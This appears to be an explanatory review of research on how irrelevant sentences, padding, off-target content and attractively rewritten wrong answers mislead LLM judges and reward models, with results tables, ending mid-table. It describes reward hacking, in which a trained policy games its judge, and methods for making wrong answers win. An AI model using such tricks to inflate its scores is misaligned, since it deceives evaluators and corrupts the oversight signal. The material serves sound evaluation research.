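# How irrelevant detail and rich content hide errors from AI judges

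## What are model judges, and how could extra content hide an error from them?

A model judge is a language model that stands in for a human grader, scoring an answer or picking the best of several. The answers usually come from another language model. Developers turned to model judges because the alternatives work poorly for open-ended text. In their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note that older automatic metrics often miss fluency, coherence and creativity, while human ratings take too much time and money for large evaluations. Model judges are cheaper. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) put the cost of a thousand verdicts, each with a short written explanation, at between $0.31 and $7.28 across five current models.

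The judge reads the whole answer, including parts that have little to do with the question. A wrong answer can still be long, fluent and full of true statements. Its grade then depends on how the judge treats everything around the mistake.

### Four forms of judge

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives an instruction, a question and two answers, and picks the better answer. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) built CALM, a benchmark of twelve judge biases that mostly uses pairwise comparisons. CALM's instruction asks the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the judge to ignore length, but depth and detail are hard to show in few words. Accuracy is only one of the six criteria, and the instruction doesn't state how much weight each should get.

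Pointwise scoring means grading one answer alone, usually with a number. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked for scores from 1 to 10, with and without detailed criteria. Li and colleagues note that pointwise scores can disagree with side-by-side comparisons: a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the lower-scored answer when it sees both together. A bias found in comparisons may therefore be absent or reversed in single scores.

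A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that the judge checks one by one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) prints the instruction for one such judge, which must return true or false for every criterion without explanation. Criteria with negative weights describe bad behaviour, so an answer loses points when the judge marks one true. A program then adds up the weights of the criteria marked true. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as a false claim.

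A reward model is a model that developers train specifically to judge answers. Lukassen and colleagues describe it as typically a language model that outputs a single numerical score instead of text. It learns from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one labeled. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether the model detected a particular mistake.

### From grading to training

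On a leaderboard, a judge's mistake misranks an answer and perhaps the model that wrote it. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) writes answers to a prompt, the judge or reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, a judge's small preference for extra sentences can train the policy to add them routinely.

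Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built known biases into a judge so that they could watch a policy exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for hacking in the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from a different model family. The gap stays constant if the training judge is merely generous, but widens during training if the policy is hacking the reward.

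Shifts in a judge's output also affect training, even when they are too small to change the winner. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of text. In four of their tests, such as those with a fake citation or an emotional tone, the typical model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts. A benchmark that counts winners would record no change, but a policy trained with the probability as its reward would be rewarded for the shift.

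Even without reinforcement learning, a judge can influence a model when developers use high-scoring answers as training examples. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a small model on 50 clean answers and another on 50 high-scoring answers with biasing features. A judge built on GPT-4o gave the first copy 8.86 and the second 8.46, while JudgeLM, an open model specialised in judging, gave them 8.51 and 8.57. The two judges favoured different training sets, though the gaps were small and the test had only 92 questions.

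### Four kinds of added content

Take the question "How long does sunlight take to reach the Earth?" The correct answer is a little over eight minutes. Suppose a model replies "About eight seconds" and then adds one more sentence.

| Kind of addition | What it contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | Nothing on the topic | "My neighbour's cat prefers tuna to chicken." |
| Padding | Words on the topic, but no new information | "That is the time the Sun's light needs to get here." |
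| Off-target content | Information that does not answer the question | "The Sun's surface has a temperature of about 5,500 °C." |
| Relevant detail | Information that bears on the answer | "The Sun is 150 million kilometres away, and light covers 300,000 kilometres a second." |

The relevant detail here exposes the mistake, since 150 million divided by 300,000 is 500 seconds. A judge that does the division has better grounds for rejecting the answer than it would without the detail, but if it skips the division, it sees two correct figures beside a wrong one.

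Experiments differ in where they put the added content. Ye and colleagues put a distractor, an unrelated sentence inserted to test its effect, in the judge's prompt but outside both answers. Their distractor was a note that one of the assistants loves eating pasta. Gao and colleagues worked irrelevant details into the answer itself. The second design better shows what a policy could gain by rambling, because a policy controls its answer but not the rest of the prompt.

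Padding is the kind of extra content that has been studied longest. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defined verbosity bias as favouring longer answers even when they are less clear or less accurate, and tested judges on answers with repetitive lists. For CALM, GPT-4-Turbo lengthened answers, following instructions to add only redundant phrases and no new information. One padded answer from Lukassen and colleagues, to an arithmetic problem about the price of a pen, ends with "it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1".

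Off-target content and relevant detail are harder to tell apart because the difference depends on what the person asking wanted. A filler claim is true and supported but irrelevant to the question, like the sentence about the Sun's temperature, which is easy to support from a reference work. The literature has several overlapping names for judges' preference for such material. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a "completeness bias" towards more comprehensive answers, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a "concreteness bias" towards numbers, citations and technical terms, without enough regard for whether they are correct.

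"Rich content" is the least consistently defined of these labels. Some researchers use it to mean attractive formatting, which *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) treats as "beauty" bias. Gao and colleagues use it to mean elaborate substance, such as extensive context and examples, although their definition also includes flowery language. The difference matters for hidden errors because a paragraph of background, unlike bold type, may give a judge a dozen more claims to check. Here, the term refers to substance.

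### Three effects on the grade of a wrong answer

Added content can cause the judge to miss the error and grade the answer as if it were right. The judge may instead detect the error and mark the answer down for it, but give so much credit for the extra material that the grade stays high. It may also penalise the added content, which lowers the grade further.

A judge's final score often doesn't show whether the judge missed an error or noticed it but gave enough credit elsewhere to outweigh it. For example, two judges might each give up to five points for correctness and up to five for depth. Both give the bare reply "About eight seconds" one point for correctness and one for depth, a total of 2. Then a paragraph on the Sun's structure is added to the reply. Judge A no longer catches the mistake, so it gives five points for correctness and leaves depth at one. Judge B still gives one point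 for correctness but raises depth to five because of the added paragraph, so both totals are 6.

The two judges need different fixes, though. Judge A needs help finding errors, such as a reference answer or a separate fact check. Judge B has already found the error and needs to give it more weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for rubrics. Verifier failure occurs when the training judge credits a criterion that stronger judges reject. Rubric-design limitations occur when strong judges using the rubric prefer an answer that strong judges without it rate worse overall. The match with Judges A and B is loose, since verifier failure covers any wrongly credited criterion, including one that requires a fact the answer leaves out. A rubric may also have no criterion that covers the error. The error then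 has zero weight, so any credited addition outweighs it, whether or not the judge would have noticed the error if asked.

A judge's explanation doesn't always reveal what influenced its score. Ye and colleagues found judges that openly favoured answers with fake citations. They also found judges that scored an answer higher when it was presented as a refined version, without mentioning the refinement as a reason. A more direct test is to plant an error in an otherwise sound answer and ask the judge whether the answer contains a mistake.

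A judge that penalises extra content will seem to have good judgement in any experiment that adds such content only to the wrong answers. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models by attaching invented citations to answers. When the citation was on the worse answer, the typical model's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.81. When it was on the better answer, accuracy fell to 0.41. The model tended to choose whichever answer lacked the citation, and was no better at telling the answers apart.

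### Accuracy, robustness and consistency

Three simple shares describe most of the experiments on altered answers:

- Accuracy = items on which the judge gives the correct verdict ÷ all items.
- Robustness rate (RR) = items with the same verdict before and after the alteration ÷ all items.
- Consistency rate (CR) = items with the same verdict when the judge sees the identical, unaltered input again ÷ all items.

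Measuring a judge's accuracy requires a known correct verdict, and what counts as correct depends on the dataset. In CALM's fact-related set, GPT-4-Turbo wrote both answers to every question and was told to make both factually right. The worse answer is only less clear and coherent. High accuracy on this set shows that the judge recognises good exposition, but not whether it would catch a false statement.

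RR alone doesn't show how far an addition sways a judge, because some verdicts would have changed anyway. Many judges generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. In the results of Ye and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo had an RR of 0.855 when a note mentioned the social identity of an assistant, meaning that about one verdict in seven changed. The judge's CR on that dataset was 0.856, so about as many verdicts changed when it was simply asked again. When the experimenters instead rewrote answers in an emotional tone, RR was 0.653 against a CR of 0.990, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

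Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract RR from CR and call the difference the excess, the share of verdicts that change beyond what repetition alone produces. Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance, and an added sentence by itself would change 20. Chance reverses about 2 of those 20 changes and changes about 8 of the remaining 80 verdicts. The experimenter sees 18 + 8 = 26 changes, so RR is 0.74, CR is 0.90 and the excess is 0.16, below the true effect of 0.20. The excess is too low for an inconsistent judge, but it does not overstate the effect as long as chance changes verdicts on altered and repeated prompts equally often.

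The correction can reverse a ranking. The typical typed decision model in the study looked more robust than the typical 2026 language-model judge in eight of eleven tests when measured by RR alone, but in only three when measured by the excess. The typed models almost never changed a verdict by chance, and under RR this steadiness looked like resistance to bias.

RR and CR measure only whether verdicts change, so a judge that always prefers the wrong answer, with or without padding, scores a perfect 1 on both. Researchers can identify that judge by measuring accuracy, but they need the measures of signal detection theory to tell whether a judge has become worse at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones or more lenient towards all of them. When the alteration makes an answer worse, for instance by adding an error to the better of two answers, the verdict should change, so a high RR counts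 against the judge.

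## What does an irrelevant sentence do to a judge's verdict?

The simplest way to test whether extra content sways a judge is to add a sentence unrelated to the question and ask for the verdict again. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) included an early version of this test in CoBBLEr, a benchmark of six judge biases. They called a judge's susceptibility to irrelevant sentences attentional bias. The judge reads an instruction, a reference answer and two answers from systems with made-up names, System Star and System Square. The irrelevant sentence comes after both answers. The judge must then name the system whose answer is more coherent, without explaining why.

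*Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) reran the benchmark on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to test ways of reducing the biases. The benchmark has 50 questions, each answered by 16 models. The judge compares each of the 120 possible pairs of answers twice, so testing a single bias takes 50 × 120 × 2 = 12,000 verdicts. Even with that many verdicts, the test reveals little about hidden errors, because an answer with a wrong date can be perfectly coherent and a one-line verdict doesn't show whether the judge paid attention to the distractor.

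### More changed verdicts than chance explains

Ye and colleagues extended the test in CALM. They used 439 pairs of answers from five public preference datasets, which cover areas such as code, truthfulness and role-play. In each pair, the dataset labels one answer as better. Six judges compared the answers with and without a distractor about one of the assistants.

The discussion of the results mentions irrelevant content "in responses", but the appendix confirms that the distractor was outside the answers, right after both of them. Besides the remark about pasta, the distractor says that the assistant likes trying foreign desserts. CALM therefore measures how a judge reacts to irrelevant remarks about an answer's author.

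The table gives each judge's RR with the distractor, its CR on the same dataset and the excess (CR minus RR).

| Judge | RR | CR | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.713 | 0.906 | 0.193 |
| GPT-4o | 0.790 | 0.925 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.729 | 0.856 | 0.127 |
| Qwen2 | 0.785 | 0.904 | 0.119 |
| GLM-4 | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.070 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.878 | 0.915 | 0.037 |

ChatGPT changed 29% of its verdicts when the distractor was present, against 9% when it judged the same prompt again. The excess of 19 points is about 85 of the 439 pairs, compared with about 16 for Claude-3.5. GPT-4-Turbo has an RR close to ChatGPT's, but it also changes more verdicts without a distractor, so its excess is a third smaller.

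Judges may be unusually easy to sway on these pairs. They almost never contradicted themselves on CALM's fact-related set, where CR was at least 0.97 for all six. Ye and colleagues suggest that answers in the preference data are closer in quality, so a bias can more easily decide the outcome. They ran the distraction test only on the preference data, so CALM doesn't show whether a remark about pasta would also sway a judge when one answer is clearly better.

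RR also doesn't show which answer gained from a changed verdict. In Ye and colleagues' results, RR averaged 0.774 across the six judges when the distractor was about the better answer's author and 0.796 when it was about the worse answer's author. They conclude that irrelevant information does more harm to strong answers.

The two-point gap is small. To see what it can mean, suppose a judge picks the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs, and an answer loses half its wins when the distractor names it. The judge would then change 35 verdicts when the distractor names the better answer, but only 15 when it names the worse one. A judge that penalises the named answer should therefore change its verdict more often when the distractor names the better one, because that answer has more wins to lose.

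GPT-4o and Qwen2 roughly fit this pattern. After subtracting chance, GPT-4o changed about 18% of its verdicts when the distractor named the better answer's author and 10% when it named the worse one's. For Qwen2, the shares were about 16% and 8%. The two shares were close for ChatGPT, GPT-4-Turbo and GLM-4. Claude-3.5 showed the reverse, with 1% and 6%, as would happen if it slightly favoured the answer whose author the distractor described. So CALM's average combines judges that may have reacted in opposite directions.

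In a separate test, Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3.5 to look for bias in the judging prompts. Both identified the distractor every time, though they caught deliberately illogical reasoning only about half the time. GPT-4-Turbo still changed 27% of its verdicts when it judged with the distractor present, 13 points more than chance explains. A judge that is looking for bias has more reason to examine the remark about pasta, but it seems unlikely that these judges changed their verdicts because they failed to see that the remark was irrelevant.

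### The named answer usually loses

To find out which answer an irrelevant sentence hurts, researchers need to measure accuracy separately for each target. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) did this with five judges in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 are ordinary language models. DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b, a smaller model based on Llama 3.3, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

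The distractor was a sentence such as "Answer B will go hiking this weekend." According to the captions, it was inserted into one of the options, but in the printed examples it comes right after the question, before either answer. As in CALM, the sentence names an answer without being part of it. Each of the eight datasets had 100 items, and the results are averages of three runs. The table shows mean accuracy over the five judges.

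| Dataset | No distractor | Distractor names the correct answer | Distractor names an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO (varied tasks) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Orca-DPO (academic queries) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Py-DPO (programming) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Truthy-DPO (factual accuracy) | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Chemistry | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
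| History | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Psychology | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The first four datasets contain preference pairs, where "correct" means the answer the dataset labels as better. In all four, accuracy fell when the sentence named the correct answer and rose when it named the incorrect one. As with the typed decision models and invented citations, the rise reflects a move away from the named answer, not better judgement.

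The published figures for Emerton-DPO also show how many verdicts changed in each direction. Each pair has only two possible verdicts, so every change turns a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right. When the distractor named the correct answer, RR was 0.76, so 24 of 100 verdicts changed. Accuracy fell by 18 points, so about 21 verdicts went from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. When the distractor named the incorrect answer, 17 verdicts changed and accuracy rose by 9 points, so about 13 went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Some of these changes are due to chance, but most went against the named answer.

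The fall is twice the size of the rise mainly because correct answers had more wins to lose. Out of 100 pairs, the correct answer originally won 75 and lost a net 18, or 24% of its wins. The incorrect answer originally won 25 and lost a net 9, or 36%, so judges did not penalize the named answer less when it was the worse one.

Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 18% on Emerton-DPO, compared with changes of no more than 4% on the factual datasets. The 18% is a relative fall, from 0.68 to 0.56, while the 4% is in percentage points, so the fair comparison is 12 points against at most 4.

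Reasoning seems to offer some protection. When the sentence named the correct answer, DeepSeek-V3 lost 30 points on Emerton-DPO, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same family, lost 12. Llama 3.3 lost 20, and R1-70b, the reasoning model built on it, lost 4. The advantage is less clear when averaged over the four preference datasets, where DeepSeek-R1 lost about 7 points and GPT-4o about 8.

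Differences of a few points for one judge mean little in this study. GPT-4o's baseline accuracy on Emerton-DPO, without any distractor, was 0.80 in this experiment. On the same dataset, its baseline was 0.76 in the paper's experiment on majority opinion, 0.66 in the one on false authority and 0.78 in the one on answer order. A judge whose baseline moves by up to 14 points could easily gain or lose 5 by chance. The agreement between the four preference datasets is better evidence than any single judge's result.

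### Why factual questions looked safer

On the four factual datasets, mean accuracy changed by at most three points. Wang and colleagues interpret the small changes for reasoning models as a sign that these models resist distraction better when the content is factual. That may be true, but the task format also changed. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, and the judge had to choose the correct option from ten. This is closer to solving a problem than to grading someone's answer, and there is a separate research literature on distractors in mathematics problems.

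With ten options, an irrelevant sentence about one incorrect option, such as "option F is going hiking", often makes no difference because the judge was never going to choose that option. Naming the correct option is a fairer test, but the average effect was still small, ranging from a gain of one point to a loss of three. Individual judges varied more. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy in psychology fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

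Judges also changed many of their choices even when their accuracy stayed about the same. In chemistry, the average judge changed 28% of its choices, whichever kind of option the sentence named. GPT-4o changed about 60%, yet its accuracy fell only from 0.30 to 0.26 or 0.28. A judge with accuracy this low is probably guessing on many questions, and its guesses may differ from run to run even without a distractor. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and RR but not CR, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the changes came from distraction and how many from guessing.

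### An example that goes the other way

In the paper's one detailed example of a distracted judge, the distractor named the worse answer and that answer won, which doesn't follow the average pattern. DeepSeek-R1 had to compare two answers about where a pear was at the beginning of a story. Both answers put it in a red suitcase, and the second also explained how the story supports this. The distractor was a sentence saying that Answer A would go hiking. The summary of the model's reasoning first describes this sentence as unrelated, then mentions a possible typo and starts to examine how the prompt is put together. The model finally picks Answer A, which the dataset counts as the wrong choice.

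Both the example and CALM's detection test show that a judge can recognise a sentence as irrelevant and still let it affect its verdict. This is a reason to be cautious about remedies that only tell the judge to ignore distractions or reflect on its own bias.

It also shows how far these experiments are from testing hidden errors. Neither answer about the pear was false, and the judge's "mistake" was to choose the one that the dataset labels as worse. Truthy-DPO comes closer, since its pairs are meant to differ in factual accuracy. An irrelevant sentence naming the correct answer lowered mean accuracy there from 0.63 to 0.57. But the judges already chose the wrong answer in 37 of 100 pairs without that sentence, so it was a minor problem compared with their ordinary difficulty in telling the answers apart.

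### Would a policy gain by adding such sentences?

If a blunt irrelevant sentence, such as one about pasta or hiking, makes an answer lose more comparisons on average, adding one looks like a poor way for a policy to earn reward, at least on the preference data from Wang and colleagues. This penalty is one of three effects that extra content can have on a wrong answer's grade.

This inference is limited because the sentence was outside the answer, where a policy can't add text. When "Answer B will go hiking this weekend" follows the question, a judge may treat it as part of the user's instructions and try to interpret it, as DeepSeek-R1 did. At the end of an answer, the same sentence would more likely look like a flaw in that answer or extra text to skip, so the judge might penalize it more heavily or not at all.

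Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, put the irrelevant text inside the answer. They mainly aimed to develop an audit that uses a small set of human-confirmed verdicts to find and reverse verdicts that people would probably reject. To test whether the audit holds up under bias, they attacked the judges in several ways. For the distraction attack, they took a pair of answers that a judge had already compared, appended CALM's remark about pasta and desserts to the losing answer, and had the same judge compare the pair again.

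Zhang and colleagues report that the judge's agreement with human preferences fell greatly under all their attacks, including this one. If irrelevant text only hurt the answer that contains it, the losing answer should have lost again, and agreement should have stayed the same.

Agreement can fall only if verdicts change. Since nothing was added to the original winner, the answer with the pasta text must have been judged more favorably in at least some pairs. Chance is a poor explanation for a large fall. Some verdicts would change if the same comparisons were repeated, but the new verdicts should match human preferences about as often as the original ones did. Ties, which the prompt allowed, may account for part of the fall. A judge that moves from a clear winner to a tie no longer agrees with a person who preferred that winner, even though the answer with the pasta text hasn't won.

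When agreement falls by a large amount, the attack must also have reversed many more verdicts than the net number of agreements lost, unless the reversals were concentrated in pairs that the judge had originally got right. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 60% of pairs, and its verdicts are equally likely to be reversed whether or not it agreed at first. Out of every 100 reversed verdicts, 60 break an agreement and 40 create one, so the net loss is only 20 agreements.

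The result conflicts with the pattern in Wang and colleagues' preference data. One possible reason is that three of the four judges in the audit were weak even before the attacks. These three, versions of Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llemma, have only seven billion parameters each. Depending on the type of question, Mistral agreed with people on 38 to 59% of comparisons and Qwen2.5 on 56 to 69%. A judge that is poor at telling which answer is better may be easier to sway with any added text. It may also favour the attacked answer because it is longer, in which case it hardly matters that the added text about pasta is irrelevant.

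The other obvious difference is where the distractor was placed, but the two explanations are hard to separate because the studies also used different questions. A direct test would give the same judge the same pairs and distractor, once outside the answers and once inside the losing one. It would also add the distractor to the winning answer, because a policy's expected reward depends on both how often the added text makes a losing answer win and how often it makes a winning answer lose. Adding it only to losing answers can reveal only the first.

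There is even less evidence about current judges. CALM's judges date from 2024, and the newest in Wang and colleagues' study is DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025. The audit's fourth judge, GPT-5.4-mini, is a 2026 model, but we can't predict how it would respond from a fall in agreement among seven-billion-parameter judges. The finding is most relevant to developers who train policies against small open judges, since those policies might gain reward for an irrelevant sentence instead of losing it.

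## Do padded or off-target answers beat shorter correct ones?

Padded or off-target answers sometimes beat shorter correct ones, especially when the extra material looks relevant. Judges can easily dismiss an unrelated remark, but they can't automatically reject restated conclusions or background, because good answers include these too. In the tests below, plain padding changed 2 to 11% of judges' verdicts beyond chance, while more elaborate rewriting of wrong answers raised one small judge's error rate by ten percentage points.

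### Padding

CALM's padding was less obvious than the repetitive lists in the 2023 MT-Bench paper. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo lengthen only the worse answer in each of the 500 pairs in the fact-related set (300 on mathematics and 200 on science). The table gives each judge's robustness rate (RR), consistency rate (CR) and excess.

| Judge | RR | CR | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.884 | 0.994 | 0.110 |
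| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.098 |
| GLM-4 | 0.887 | 0.970 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.915 | 0.990 | 0.075 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.952 | 0.999 | 0.047 |
| GPT-4o | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.021 |

The excess is about 55 of the 500 pairs for Qwen2 and about 10 for GPT-4o. These shares are small, but in most of these pairs one answer was probably clearly better, so the padding had to make up for a large difference in quality. Padding might change more verdicts between answers of similar quality, but CALM doesn't test that.

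Only the worse answer was padded, so a judge biased against padding would mostly keep its verdicts. GPT-4o's RR of 0.977 could therefore mean that padding didn't affect its verdicts or that it was biased against padding. Ye and colleagues report that some judges became biased against very long answers, while others favored answers more as they got longer.

In the bias-detection test, GPT-4-Turbo identified the padding 90% of the time and Claude-3.5 every time. As with the distractor, recognising it didn't stop GPT-4-Turbo from changing some of its verdicts.

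Zhang and colleagues repeated their attack, this time padding the losing answers instead of adding the remark about pasta. Agreement with human preferences again fell greatly, even though the judge's prompt included an instruction not to let length influence the verdict. Padding seems to have helped some losing answers, at least with the study's judges, which were mostly small models.

The type of question may matter too. Zhang and colleagues' audit restored less agreement on programming and mathematics questions than on advice and writing questions. They infer that judges depend less on presentation when a question has an objectively correct answer, which would fit the small effects in CALM.

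### Answers that miss the question

An off-target answer can be accurate and well written but still useless to the person who asked. In one example from *BiasScope*, a small judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared two answers about writing a good résumé and chose the one that focused on cover letters.

LLMBar, a 2023 benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, tests AI judges on pairs of answers. In its adversarial part, each pair contains a correct answer and one that fails the task but that the designers made superficially appealing. A judge that favors polish will tend to pick the wrong one.

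Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran thirteen judges on this part, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat. They wanted to know whether a simpler test that needs no correct labels could predict a judge's errors, so they took a separate set of questions and showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted on 7% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14% for GPT-5-Chat and 28% for Claude 3 Haiku, the least consistent of the thirteen.

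Judges with more conflicting verdicts also tended to make more errors on LLMBar, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean that both tests ranked the judges in the same order). A judge without a firm view of which answer is right may be easily swayed by both the order of the answers and their polish. General ability could also explain the correlation, since a stronger model may do better on both tests. The correlation doesn't show how often even the best judge picked the wrong answer.

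The conflicts became much more common when all the answers came from one model and were therefore closer in quality. The share rose to 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for GPT-5-Chat. Feng and colleagues added no padding, but the result is relevant to padding because a judge used in training often compares several answers from the same policy. If the judge has no stable preference between them, a small advantage in length or apparent depth could decide the verdict.

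### Making wrong answers more attractive

All these experiments test a weakness that someone had already thought of. *BiasScope* describes an automatic search for new ones, in which a larger "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, looks for patterns in a judge's mistakes:

1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to a known bias, such as a preference for length or for cited authorities.
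2. The judge compares the rewritten answer with the better one and explains its choice.
3. If the judge chose wrongly, it must justify the choice in more detail. The teacher reads the justification, names the bias that seems to lie behind it, and merges duplicates.
4. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a second dataset to appeal to each new bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list and the next round can use it.

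The second dataset, JudgeBench, has 620 pairs of answers from coding, general knowledge, mathematics and logical reasoning. In each pair, one answer is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong. The teacher could change the reasoning and style but was told to keep the final answer word for word, so it made wrong answers more attractive without correcting them. This test is therefore more relevant to hidden errors than CALM's padding test, where both answers were meant to be right.

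The search found an "elaboration bias" in Qwen3-8B, a preference for detail that doesn't make an answer more relevant or accurate. It also found an "accuracy bias", a preference for answers that look precise even when the details are wrong. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the judge chose the wrong answer.

| Rewriting of the wrong answer | Code | Knowledge | Maths | Reasoning | Overall |
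|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 39.9 | 27.9 | 35.8 | 36.7 |
| Elaboration | 50.7 | 48.3 | 30.4 | 54.4 | 46.8 |
| Accuracy (precise-looking detail) | 39.7 | 51.0 | 32.1 | 51.4 | 46.4 |
| Length | 46.6 | 46.2 | 29.5 | 47.7 | 43.5 |
| Moral licensing | 38.4 | 39.9 | 27.7 | 38.3 | 37.1 |

Elaboration made the judge get a net 63 more of the 620 pairs wrong, equal to about 16% of those it had originally judged correctly. On reasoning questions its error rate reached 54%, worse than chance. Precise-looking detail added almost as many errors overall and slightly more on knowledge questions, but made no difference on code.

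The error rate might have risen because the teacher accidentally corrected some of the wrong answers while rewriting. To check this, the researchers had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compare the final answers in three of the rewritten datasets. The share of "wrong" answers that matched the correct one rose from 6.6% before rewriting to 8.5% after, far too little to explain the ten-point rise in the error rate.

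A larger model might also have improved the writing in general. The last row of the table is some evidence against this. The error rate barely changed when the same teacher rewrote the same answers to appeal to "moral licensing", the idea that ethical remarks can make questionable advice seem acceptable. Rewriting alone seems to have little effect, unless the teacher left those answers almost unchanged because ethical remarks don't belong in a maths solution.

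That row also shows a weakness in the search, which accepts a bias after any increase in errors. Qwen3-8B's error rate on the unaltered pairs ranged from 36.6 to 37.1% over the four rounds, so the 37.1% for moral licensing may not reflect any effect. The results for elaboration and precise-looking detail are well outside that range.

The names of the biases need similar caution. Qwen3-8B's list has separate entries for elaboration, explanation, educational value and education, but all four describe a preference for detailed explanations. Each raised the error rate by 8 to 10 points, so they are probably one tendency found four times. The list for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the weakest judge, has 48 entries. It includes both a preference for simple explanations and a preference for complex ones, so the teacher can find a name for almost any mistake.

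Across seven judges, the accepted biases raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 points. This figure is probably somewhat too high for new questions, because the researchers chose the biases and measured their effect on the same 620 pairs. The largest average increase was in mathematics, at 11.1 points, although Qwen3-8B held up well. So mathematics isn't always safe from this kind of influence, even though padding had small effects in CALM.

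We can't tell from the error rates whether the judges missed the mistakes or noticed them but decided that other qualities mattered more. The prompt asked which answer was "more helpful/accurate", without saying what to do if one answer was more helpful and the other more accurate.

### How stronger judges did

The researchers also used this kind of rewriting to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten versions of each of the 620 wrong answers, based on ten biases first found in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and kept only the versions that Qwen3-32B wrongly preferred whichever answer came first. People then checked these and removed pairs whose answers agreed, which left 1,178 pairs.

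| Judge | Error on JudgeBench (%) | Error on JudgeBench-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4 | 67.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4 | 47.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9 | 20.4 |

GPT-4o's 74.7% comes from pairs that had all fooled another strong judge, Qwen3-32B, and many of the underlying questions may have been hard before anyone rewrote the answers. The figure therefore doesn't show that attractive rewriting usually fools GPT-4o. Qwen3-32B's results before this filtering are more useful. It preferred 1,341 of the 6,200 rewritten answers, or 22%, to the correct answer, whichever came first. It would have preferred some of those without the rewriting, so the share that the rewriting caused is smaller.

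The benchmark does show that other judges share the weakness. Answers selected because they fooled Qwen3-32B also fooled models from other developers, and far more often than the original JudgeBench answers did. Doubao-Seed-1.6, which made the fewest errors on the original pairs, also made the fewest on this benchmark. All five judges are from 2025 or earlier, so 2026 frontier models could do considerably better.

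### Longer answers are often better

Preferring longer answers is sometimes reasonable. A complete answer usually needs more words than an incomplete one, and a judge that can't verify a proof may reasonably take careful working as a good sign. But this preference misleads the judge when an answer is long without being good, and a policy in training might learn to produce such answers.

Length did not indicate correctness in the pairs behind JudgeBench-Pro. The correct answers averaged 438 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the wrong ones averaged 450 before rewriting. To test whether length explains a judge's errors, *BiasScope* compares answers of similar length on a dataset called RewardBench. The researchers rewrote the worse answers in two ways, once to appeal to a preference for length and once to appeal to a mixture of biases, then cut the rewrites to roughly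 the length of the originals.

| Worse answers | Llama 3.1 error (%) | Tokens | Mistral error (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9 | 183 | 34.7 | 210 |
| Rewritten for length | 58.5 | 375 | 65.7 | 426 |
| Rewritten for length, then cut | 24.6 | 175 | 29.9 | 199 |
| Rewritten for mixed biases | 46.4 | 241 | 54.7 | 276 |
| Rewritten for mixed biases, then cut | 27.9 | 170 | 36.1 | 196 |

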